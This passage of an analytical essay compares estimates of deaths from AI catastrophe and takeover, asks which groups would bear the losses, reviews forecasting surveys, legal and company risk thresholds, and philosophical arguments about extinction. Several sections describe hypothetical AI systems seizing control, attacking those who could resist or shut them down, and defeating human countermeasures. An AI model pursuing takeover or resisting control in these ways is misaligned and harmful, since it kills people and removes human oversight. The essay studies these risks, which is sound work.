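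Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider survival a remote possibility. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A doctor might save the friend's life, but the warning would still be right.

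Soares had earlier argued, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), that an indifferent AI system would be fatal. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to remove people, since a species that had built one *superintelligence* (an AI system far more capable than any human) might build a rival to it. Greenblatt agrees that complete indifference would probably kill everyone. They disagree about whether AI systems would be completely indifferent and, if not, whether a little concern would help.

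*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI that cared slightly about people probably wouldn't leave them alive and free, because few of the many ways to care slightly have that result. An AI that valued humanity might edit people to suit its other preferences, much as a conservationist might remove the most painful parasites from nature. One that granted every wish might end humanity the first time somebody wished for it.

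Part of the dispute is about what counts as survival. Soares (So8res) replied to Greenblatt that most ways of saving people for sale to aliens would involve a step that most people would call death. Soares also doesn't count it as survival if an AI system replaces people with improved imitations. The two estimates would be closer if Greenblatt used that stricter definition, though Greenblatt says that counting forced digital copying as death would change the numbers little.

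A reader of Greenblatt's notes raised a more substantial objection. Someone who thinks a peach is worth $5 and an apple 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of all reachable galaxies may still be an entire galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and an AI system that even slightly preferred that galaxy to human survival would likewise let everyone die. Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*: the chess program Stockfish defends its pawns tenaciously although it has no human passion to win.

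Greenblatt replied that a system could care about humans in another way, giving up a small fraction of its resources however much it had. Greenblatt thinks most people would not kill a planet of aliens to gain one more galaxy. It is unclear which kind of concern training would produce in a superintelligence, or whether either would last once the system could change itself.

In a reply to Soares's 2023 essay, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at about 50%. He thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days matters little to a system with no rivals, but it could decide a war between two evenly matched systems. Soares expects such fights to be short because one system would probably gain a decisive advantage.

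Near-certainty of extinction seems hard to justify when so much depends on the preferences of systems that don't exist yet. Greenblatt's 85% estimate is also open to doubt, because more than half of the case for it relies on trade with parties that may not exist or may not care about humans.

### Whether half of humanity could die

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin doubts for a different reason that a takeover would kill about half of humanity. He expects either relatively few deaths or near-total extinction.

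Levin doubts that an AI takeover would kill billions of people and leave billions alive, partly because people would resist. If the oceans were about to boil, people would attack whatever was heating them, and the AI system would either lose or exterminate humanity to end the threat. For billions to die while billions lived, the system would have to care enough about people to avoid exterminating them, but too little to avoid killing billions by accident. Levin thinks few systems would fall in that range.

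Defences can also collapse suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they are full, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until the day it is defeated. Levin compares the likely pattern of deaths with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill 35% or 50% of the passengers. Levin also doubts that a rogue system would calculate carefully enough to notice how few resources it would need to spare people, because current models that defy humans are usually hallucinating or acting out a malicious character.

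Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures appear to cover superintelligence in general, including cases where it never takes over. Levin also says that about 89% of people would be expected to die if there were a takeover. That matches the other figures if takeovers make up the first two categories and half of humanity dies, on average, in the second:

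(29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 89%

Greenblatt's comparable figure is about 50%.

The airliner comparison is weaker than it looks because passengers crash together, while humanity is spread over thousands of cities and many more villages. The Black Death killed many Europeans but left many others alive. Unlike plague, however, an AI system might change its methods to reach the survivors. Levin's argument is therefore more convincing for a powerful system that keeps attacking than for an attack that fails or stops early.

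Levin's 63% also includes disasters that most people would call large. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, more than five times the WHO's estimate of excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. Many partial failures would fit in this category, and these are the cases in which death rates could differ most between groups.

### Whether a takeover would harm everyone alike

A common view is that misaligned AI threatens everyone alike, so it makes no sense to ask whether the disadvantaged would suffer more. This is true by definition if everyone dies, and it may be almost true whenever the AI systems are overwhelmingly powerful. Link and Phelan argued that money and connections protect people from dangers that somebody knows how to avoid. Nobody knows how to avoid an AI system that is rebuilding the planet.

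Even in an extinction, some communities could outlive others by generations. Greenblatt's definition of extinction allows up to 300 years between the takeover and the last death.

If there are survivors, everyone can be in danger, but not necessarily equally. An attack that killed 35% of humanity, Greenblatt's average for such cases, could kill 10% of one half of the world's people and 60% of the other.

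Location would probably matter more than income at first. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, described his team's study of how AI could cause human extinction. The team concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors because people are so numerous and widely dispersed. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the attacker would also have to find communities that had isolated themselves.

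Some of those communities would be poor and remote, while others might consist of wealthy people on islands with stores of food. But *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, from the educational site AISafety.info, warns that an AI system might ignore remote people in its first attack because they posed no threat, and later kill them as a side effect of covering the Earth with machinery.

If the system did want to save people, remoteness could become a disadvantage. A system that rushed people into shelters might start with cities, where it could collect millions quickly, and reach mountain villages last or not at all. If it wanted only for humanity to continue, it might save just a few thousand people, and it would have no obvious reason to choose the rich. Religious belief would also matter if the system saved people by copying them digitally, because many religious people might consider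 that worse than death.

### Failed attempts and the human response

An AI system too weak to overpower everyone would have to use methods people already know, such as disease, war and attacks on infrastructure. The differences in losses between groups would then probably resemble those in past disasters.

An AI-made epidemic would probably kill poorer people at higher rates within most countries, as COVID-19 did in Santiago. But poor countries could lose the protection that their young populations gave them against COVID-19. A system trying to stop people from resisting would have more reason to choose a disease that killed or disabled working-age adults than one that mainly killed the old.

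A system could also start a war, for example by faking an order to launch nuclear weapons. Greenblatt thinks a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. Xia and colleagues modelled a far higher toll for a war between the United States and Russia, with more than five billion people dying of hunger.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials during a massive cyberattack. After a week of game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. In the scenario, AI had gained control of robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, and they wanted backup systems for essential services. The exercise did not estimate deaths, but a long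 outage would probably endanger the same groups as in Puerto Rico.

People could also do great damage while trying to stop an AI system. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers detonating nuclear weapons high above the ground so that their electromagnetic pulses disable electronics. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The pulses might wreck power grids, and in the worst case hospitals would lose power while the AI system kept running on computers protected by the walls of large data centres.

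Vermeer considers this option highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances, partly because other nuclear powers might mistake it for an attack. Shutting down the internet would also disrupt essential services and might not work. The United States could attempt either measure without other countries' consent. People who had no say in building or fighting the AI system could then die for lack of electricity, and poor countries would probably take longest to repair their grids.

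### New lines of division

A takeover attempt could also divide people in ways that past disasters did not. This claim is based only on reasoning about what an AI system would need and who could stop it, because there are no data.

Living near a data centre or military base could become dangerous. Governments might bomb data centres to disable an AI system, and the system might attack bases to protect itself. Rich countries have many such sites, so their residents could be at greater risk. But the system would have reason to protect the data centres it ran on, and people nearby might keep their electricity while a city without a data centre lost it.

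Some people would be safer because they were useful. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system trying to cause extinction would need human help at first, and would later have to function without people. While it still needed help, a technician who repaired power plants might be worth more to it than a billionaire whose money had become worthless. The same skill could make the technician a target if people fought back by sabotaging equipment. Any protection that came from being useful would end once machines could do the work.

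The ability to resist could be a disadvantage. Soldiers could destroy data centres, and AI researchers could build a rival system, so an attacker might try to kill or capture both groups early. People in countries with advanced weapons and chip factories could therefore face more danger than people in countries with neither. But a credible defence might persuade a weaker system to negotiate, and the countries able to fight would then get the best terms.

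In a longer conflict, survival would depend partly on how much people relied on supply chains. A farming family with its own seed and well might outlast an office worker whose food came by lorry. This would not necessarily favour the poor, because many of the world's poorest people live in large cities and buy imported food. Farms also can't supply antibiotics or insulin, so self-sufficient people who fell ill could still die.

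These new dangers might fall mainly on the rich in the first weeks and on the poor later. Suppose that attacks on cities and military sites kill 30% of people in rich countries and 5% in poor ones. Shortages of food and medicine then kill 10% of the survivors in rich countries and 40% in poor ones. With these invented numbers, the total death rates are

rich countries: 1 − (0.70 × 0.90) = 37%

poor countries: 1 − (0.95 × 0.60) = 43%

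After the first stage, people in rich countries would have died at six times the rate of people in poor ones, but by the end poor countries would have the higher death rate. If people regained control quickly enough to restore food and medical supplies, most of the second stage might never happen, and rich countries would have suffered the greater loss.

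## What current AI risk estimates count

Very few published estimates of AI risk distinguish between groups of people who would be harmed. Some give only the chance that AI kills everyone, so an assessment based on them alone would be extinction-only. Others give the chance that deaths or damage pass a certain level, and an assessment based on those alone would be aggregate-only. Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of humanity, but the estimate doesn't specify which people would die. One recent study does divide people into groups, but by their role in the AI economy, not by income, age, sex or country.

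### The chance that everyone dies

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, gave a widely reported estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. In September 2026, his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest at the race to build superintelligence. Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026).

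An epidemic that killed a billion people would not count towards that 10%, though Hubinger may still think it would matter a great deal.

Public debate often uses one name, "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, for estimates of quite different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several together. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include a war or a dictatorship that most people survive. Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's board, wrote that "most people could die" if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligence, an outcome that would be both a takeover and a partial failure.

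Small changes in a question's wording also affect the estimates. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question specified loss of control as the cause. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the narrower question should have produced the lower estimate.

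### Forecasts of deaths and damage

Forecasters who estimate both catastrophe and extinction usually think catastrophe is much more likely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists in global risks and for "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths from any cause, including nuclear war and natural disease.

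Subtracting the median extinction estimate from the median catastrophe estimate suggests that catastrophes with survivors made up about 70% of the experts' catastrophe risk and 90% of the superforecasters'. This is only a rough guide, because the gap between two medians can differ from the median of the individual gaps. Suppose three experts put catastrophe at 10%, 20% and 40%, and extinction at 6%, 1% and 30% respectively. The medians are 20% and 6%, as in the tournament, and the gap between them is 14 points. But the individual experts' gaps are 4, 19 and 10 points, with a median of 10.

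Those forecasts are four years old and not specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun a three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it describes in *Introducing LEAP*. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute used LEAP to ask AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about major harm from AI, and it reports the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

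The smaller event in the survey was AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters gave a higher figure than experts here, although they had been the less worried group in 2022. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens, there is a 50% chance it will come by 2035.

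The larger event was an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the "slow" scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the "rapid" one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
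| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Getting one overall figure from this table requires the chance of each scenario. If rapid progress had a 25% chance and slow progress the other 75% (invented numbers), the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would be

(0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 2%) = 4%

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

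Most partial failures would fall between the two events. COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, far below a tenth of humanity. Even the smallest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled, which would kill about 280 million people, would not reach that threshold. Both would pass the lower threshold, as would an AI error that crashed a single airliner. The 62% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

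Neither forecast depends on who dies. Imagine three people who all expect a catastrophe to kill exactly 10% of humanity, in a world where one person in five lives in a rich country. With invented death rates, their expectations might be:

| Forecaster | Deaths in rich countries | Deaths elsewhere | Deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 12% | 10% |
| C | 42% | 2% | 10% |

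Forecaster B expects the death rate outside rich countries to be six times the rate inside them, while Forecaster C expects the rate inside them to be 21 times the rate outside. If all three forecasters gave the catastrophe the same probability, their answers to the LEAP question would be identical.

The panel's reasons contain some clues about who would bear the losses. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, and then by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. If they are right about infrastructure, the hurricane data from Puerto Rico, though not the forecasts themselves, suggest that old people and residents of poor districts would be in particular danger in a long failure.

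Forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If governments did, the deaths in those early disasters would have led to rules that protected other people.

Two other LEAP questions touch on where losses fall. With rapid AI progress, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The question did not cover smaller countries. For cybercrime, the experts expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress. Because these forecasts count only losses reported to the FBI, they are unlikely to include those of a shopkeeper in Lagos who loses everything to an AI-written scam.

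### Groups defined by their role in AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, comes closer to asking who would be harmed. Its 272 experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, they saw the group's answers and reasons, and could revise their own. For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity. The share given to the top level is the estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030.

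The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. They rated AI systems with dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. If organisations and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts still put five above 10% and none below 5%.

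In these estimates, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a harm without a price, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The estimates for environmental harm and for rising inequality and unemployment both stayed above 10% even with the extra measures, perhaps because either could cost $100 billion without killing a million people. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless described the top results as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions". Part of that probability is for outcomes in which far fewer people die, but the published figures don't show how much.

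The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of "actor" were to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and how responsible each was for dealing with it.

| Actor | Typical vulnerability | Typical responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Users of AI | 4–5 | At most moderate |
| Affected stakeholders, such as members of the public | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |
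| Providers of computing power and data | 2 | Comparatively low |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | – | 4–5 |

The contrast between those at risk and those responsible is a finding about who bears the losses. A company that decides how much risk to take with a new model would suffer only part of the harm if it went wrong. The researchers point out that this is common elsewhere, as in aviation, where passengers are most vulnerable to a crash while manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. Aviation has mandatory standards and liability law to make up for that, but AI so far has little of either.

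But readers can learn almost nothing from the categories about which members of the public would suffer most. A user is any entity that relies on AI without significantly modifying it, which covers both an investment bank and a diabetic who asks a chatbot about insulin. Affected stakeholders could include nearly everyone else. One of the experts proposed an extra category, because a bank with a biased AI system is in a very different position from the person it refuses a loan.

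The category of infrastructure providers also combines cloud companies with data suppliers, although much data labelling is precarious work in poor countries. Several experts commented on this difference. A rating of 2 may be much less accurate for a data labeller than for a company with a large data centre.

"Vulnerability" in the study also combines exposure with sensitivity, meaning how badly an actor would be harmed. A high score could come from frequent contact with AI, little protection, or both. Estimating a group's death rate requires separate figures for exposure and sensitivity. A farmer with little direct exposure to AI might still starve if an AI-assisted war stopped food imports.

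The experts also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable, and the sector that includes farming and manufacturing as less vulnerable. This ranking seems to reflect where organisations already use AI. It is a poor guide to where people would die, because a failure in a bank's software might physically hurt nobody, while even a modest loss of harvests could kill people who spend most of their income on food.

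The severity scale has a column for differential treatment, which runs from no difference between groups to "systemic oppression at global scale". An expert could use it to record that a disaster involved extreme discrimination, but not who the victims were.

Some experts described particular victims in their written comments. One discussed a formula that overestimates kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. Comments like this show that, if the survey had asked, the experts could have said more about who would be harmed. Of the 211 who gave a region, 167 were from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa, so they might still have known little about poor countries.

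### Thresholds in law and company policy

California's SB 53 sets its casualty threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The threshold was 100 in an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Neither version distinguishes between victims.

The law counts only harm from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Job losses spread over several years would not count, however many people lost work. The strike on the school in Minab killed about three times as many people as the threshold requires, but it would fit none of these categories if a person approved the target. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

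Reporting rules could have required information about victims. The text in AGORA requires the state's reporting system to record the date of a serious incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. A company could mention the victims in the description but does not have to. From 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary in "anonymized and aggregated" form, while the incident reports are exempt from the public records law. The state could publish deaths by age or district without identifying individuals.

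OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) uses a threshold taken from the law. When deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI considers "the scale and probability of harm" and the strength of its safeguards. Its risk tiers describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, regardless of whom the weapon would kill.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives no general number for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. For new chemical and biological weapons, the threshold is harm comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19. A disease that killed as many people as COVID-19 would meet that threshold whether it killed mostly children in poor countries or mostly old people. The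 policy also aims for the benefits of Anthropic's models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". A model could pass that test even if one group received most of the benefits and another bore most of the costs.

So neither the law's definition of catastrophe nor those of the two companies take into account who would be harmed. There are practical reasons to leave this out. Testing a model can show that it could help design a virus, but not where someone would release it. A rule based on the number of victims is also easier to enforce than one that depends on their income. These reasons are weaker for hazards whose likely victims are known in advance. A developer whose model can disable power grids could work out that dialysis patients and people who use breathing equipment at home would be among the first in danger, and warn the hospitals and utilities that serve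 them.

### Adding and comparing the numbers

Many of these events overlap, so adding their probabilities would count the same disaster more than once. Extinction is also a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, and both would pass the threshold of 50 deaths. The Delphi risks overlap too, since an AI-designed weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance of causing catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

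1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the 18 descriptions were all of the same disaster, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10%. The researchers did not estimate this combined chance, and they warn against reading their results as showing that it is high.

The combination of deaths and money in a single threshold causes another difficulty. Dividing one by the other gives the loss per death at which the two halves of each threshold would be equally serious:

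| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| SB 53 | 50 (or serious injuries) | $1 billion | $20 million |
| "Severe harm" for OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million |
| LEAP | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The thresholds in the Delphi study and LEAP imply dollar values per death that differ by a factor of 20,000, although nobody intended them as prices for a life. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as much as a million deaths in the Delphi study and as much as 50 deaths in LEAP. Monetary thresholds are also easier to reach where property is expensive, so a disaster in a poor region may have to qualify by its deaths alone.

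Forecasting studies also differ in how they summarise answers and who takes part. The Delphi study reports averages, which a few very worried people can raise, while LEAP reports medians. If nine people say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10% and the median is 1%. Many of the Delphi experts volunteered and rated only risks in their own fields, where they may be unusually concerned. In the 2022 tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so those who stayed may not have been typical.

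The institute's researchers found that members of the public gave extinction a probability about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for a percentage. In a discussion of the results, one of the institute's employees said this probably affected tournament participants less because many had already formed considered views, but nobody had tested that when the results came out.

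Estimates of different events can still sometimes be compared, as when one event includes the other. Hubinger gives extinction within a decade more than a 10% chance, which implies at least that chance of a tenth or more of humanity dying. The median LEAP expert gave that broader outcome only a 5% chance by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. Different definitions can't explain this gap, so Hubinger is much more pessimistic than the typical expert on the panel.

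The Delphi and LEAP results are harder to reconcile. Combining the median LEAP expert's 62% with the panel's one-in-four chance that the event comes by 2031 gives

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

for 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure, 21.5%, for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, although the death threshold was 20,000 times higher and the money threshold the same. They may have been more pessimistic, or they may have been thinking of political and social harms that LEAP did not count.

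## Whether a risk assessment should count only extinction

Forecasters usually think a catastrophe that leaves survivors is much more likely than extinction. An assessment could reasonably ignore such catastrophes only if extinction were so much worse that nothing else mattered by comparison. Several philosophers have argued for something close to this, and their case depends more on the people who would never be born than on the eight billion who would die.

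### The case for putting extinction first

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If survivors of the first war eventually rebuilt civilisation, nearly all of human history could still lie ahead.

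Parfit expected two very different groups to agree that extinction would be especially bad. Classical utilitarians would point to all the happiness it would prevent. Others care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in the future.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, put numbers on the argument. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, the number of future lives is

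1 billion × (1 billion years ÷ 100 years) = 10¹⁶

Reducing the risk of losing that future by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth as much as saving 100 million lives. Bostrom proposes a rule, "maxipok", to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb because people have other moral aims too. The calculation also assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person already exists.

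Ord (2020) reached a similar position in *The Precipice* after years of work on global poverty. Ord argues that future people may be even less able than today's dispossessed to protect themselves from the risks we impose on them. This argument concerns who bears the losses, and the unborn are the group with no say at all.

Neither philosopher would count extinction alone. An *existential risk*, in their sense, threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and that could happen while people were still alive. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gave the example of a catastrophe that causes civilisation to collapse and ruins the environment. An extinction-only assessment would leave out both that case and a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Ord does exclude from existential risk any disaster from which humanity would recover, however terrible, and most partial failures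 are probably of that kind.

### Two policies compared

Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies, in a world of 8 billion people. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction this century | A disaster this century that kills 160 million people |
| Chance without the policy | 1% | 10% |
| Chance with the policy | 0.9% | 4% |
| Present lives saved in expectation | 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million | 0.06 × 160 million = 9.6 million |

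An extinction-only score would credit X for cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points and give Y no credit, even if Y made the disaster impossible.

Someone who counts only people alive today, and counts them equally, would choose Y, because it saves 1.6 million more of them. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figure for future lives would choose X, because a 0.1-point cut in extinction risk protects an expected 10 trillion of them. Someone who gives priority to the worst off would need to know how rich or poor the 160 million are before choosing. The case for Y is stronger if nearly all of them are poor, but X may be better if nearly all are rich, since most of the people X saves live in poorer countries.

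If we count only people alive today, the two policies are fairly close. X would save more people per dollar if it cost less than five-sixths as much as Y. A government therefore doesn't need a theory about the distant future to spend money on preventing extinction. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites recent work that reaches this conclusion with standard cost–benefit analysis.

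### Doubts about future generations

One reply to Parfit is that extinction harms only the people it kills. Someone who is never born doesn't miss anything. On this *person-affecting* view, a war that kills everyone is worse than one that kills 99% of humanity mainly because another 80 million people die.

Parfit described a well-known difficulty for the view that a policy is bad only if it is worse for someone. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so they change who is born. If a policy ruined the climate of the 23rd century, the people living then might never have existed without it, so it would have been worse for none of them. The policy still seems wrong. But adding up all future happiness implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit found this repugnant and admitted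 that he had found no theory that avoids both problems. That is a good reason for an assessment to tell its readers if it relies on either view.

A second reply accepts that future people matter but doubts that there will be 10¹⁶ of them. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% in every century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, not ten million. With 10 billion births a century, Policy X would protect

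0.001 × 100 × 10 billion = 1 billion future lives

At a constant risk of 20% a century, the figure would be 50 million. Both figures are far smaller than 10 trillion but far larger than Y's lead of 1.6 million. Expecting a short future therefore makes the argument for X much weaker but does not reverse it. Ord also hopes the risk will fall, because humanity could act to end the present period of danger.

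Discounting can reverse the ranking. At 3% a year, a rate that governments might use for a road or a dam, a death in 100 years counts for about 5% of a death today. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* uses a rate of zero in its main calculation, on the grounds that rates like 3% are unsuitable for questions about human survival. It then tests how the results change at other rates.

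The argument for X also assumes that the population recovers from a partial catastrophe. If 160 million deaths left the population 2% smaller for ever, Policy Y would protect more of the future than X:

Policy Y: 6% × 2% = 0.12% of all future lives

Policy X: 0.1% of all future lives

Europe's population recovered from the Black Death after many generations, so a permanent loss from 2% mortality seems unlikely. But Parfit's two wars are so different because humanity could recover from one of them, and anyone who doubts that recovery should judge them much closer in badness.

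In practice, probably no one could detect a change in risk from 1% to 0.9%. Bostrom acknowledges that estimates of existential risk rely heavily on subjective judgement. If X actually cut the risk by 0.05 points, it would save 4 million present lives instead of 8 million, and no experiment could reveal the difference. Smaller disasters happen often enough for people to learn which precautions work.

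### Partial catastrophe as a step towards extinction

In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Beckstead (2015) accepted that the long-term future matters more than anything else, but denied that only extinction therefore deserves attention. Beckstead was explaining the strategy of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. Every hazard Beckstead considered, apart from AI, seemed much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. If civilisation might never fully recover from these smaller disasters, they could in total endanger the future about as much as extinction does.

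Beckstead was unsure that humanity would recover from a disaster, partly because historians don't agree on why science, wealth and political freedom advanced so quickly in the last few centuries. There was also no close precedent, since no disaster in that time has killed much more than 5% of humanity. Beckstead compared this to caring for a sapling without knowing how saplings work. A gardener who cut off 40% of its branches could not be sure that it would still grow into a great redwood. For example, a disaster might kill most of the people who know how to do original research, and science could stall for decades, during which a second disaster or a lasting dictatorship might come. Beckstead still guessed that recovery was significantly more likely than not.

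The two policies show how small the chance of permanent damage can be and still matter. Let *q* be the chance that the disaster in Policy Y permanently ruins humanity's future. Y then protects the future better than X if

6% × *q* > 0.1%

which is true when *q* is above 1 in 60. The 1918 influenza and the Second World War each killed at least 2% of humanity by Beckstead's figures, and progress continued after both, so 1 in 60 may be too high for a disaster of this size. But two or three cases can't rule it out. Even someone who cares only about the distant future has to estimate *q* before giving Y a score of zero.

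Beckstead found this argument most debatable for AI. Unlike a virus, a hostile superintelligence might look for people in bunkers. If AI disasters tend to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, as Levin expects of takeovers, an extinction-only assessment leaves out less. Beckstead's argument fits better for disasters that people cause with AI's help, such as epidemics and attacks on power grids.

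The argument gives a reason to include partial failures, but not to treat their victims as equals. It counts a partial catastrophe for its effect on later progress, which has the uncomfortable implication that the deaths of 160 million people in regions with many research universities would matter more than the same number of deaths in poor farming regions.

### How unequal loss enters the sum

Cost–benefit analysis can give less weight to the deaths of poor people than to those of rich people. To compare deaths with other costs, economists look at what people will pay for a little more safety. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*. It rises with income because poor people have less money to spend on safety.

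Suppose it rises in proportion to income to the power *e*. An analyst can offset this with a distributional weight, which falls in proportion to income to the power *h*. Multiplying the two gives

weighted value of a life ∝ incomeᵉ ÷ incomeʰ = incomeᵉ⁻ʰ

If *e* equals *h*, income cancels out and all lives count equally. If *h* is larger than *e*, poor people's lives count for more. With no weights, *h* is zero and poor people's lives count for less.

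This can change which policy an analyst recommends. In a hypothetical case, a fifth of the world's people live in rich countries and earn ten times as much as the rest, *e* is 1, and a life is valued at $10 million in a rich country and $1 million elsewhere. Policy X saves 1.6 million people in rich countries and 6.4 million elsewhere. The disaster that Policy Y addresses mainly strikes poor countries, so Y saves 0.96 million people in rich countries and 8.64 million elsewhere.

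| *h* | Value of a poor person's life relative to a rich person's | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 0.1 | $22 trillion | $18 trillion |
| 1 | 1 | $80 trillion | $96 trillion |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | $218 trillion | $283 trillion |

Without weights, X ranks higher even though it saves 1.6 million fewer people. An analyst who reported only the two totals in the first row would hide that result.

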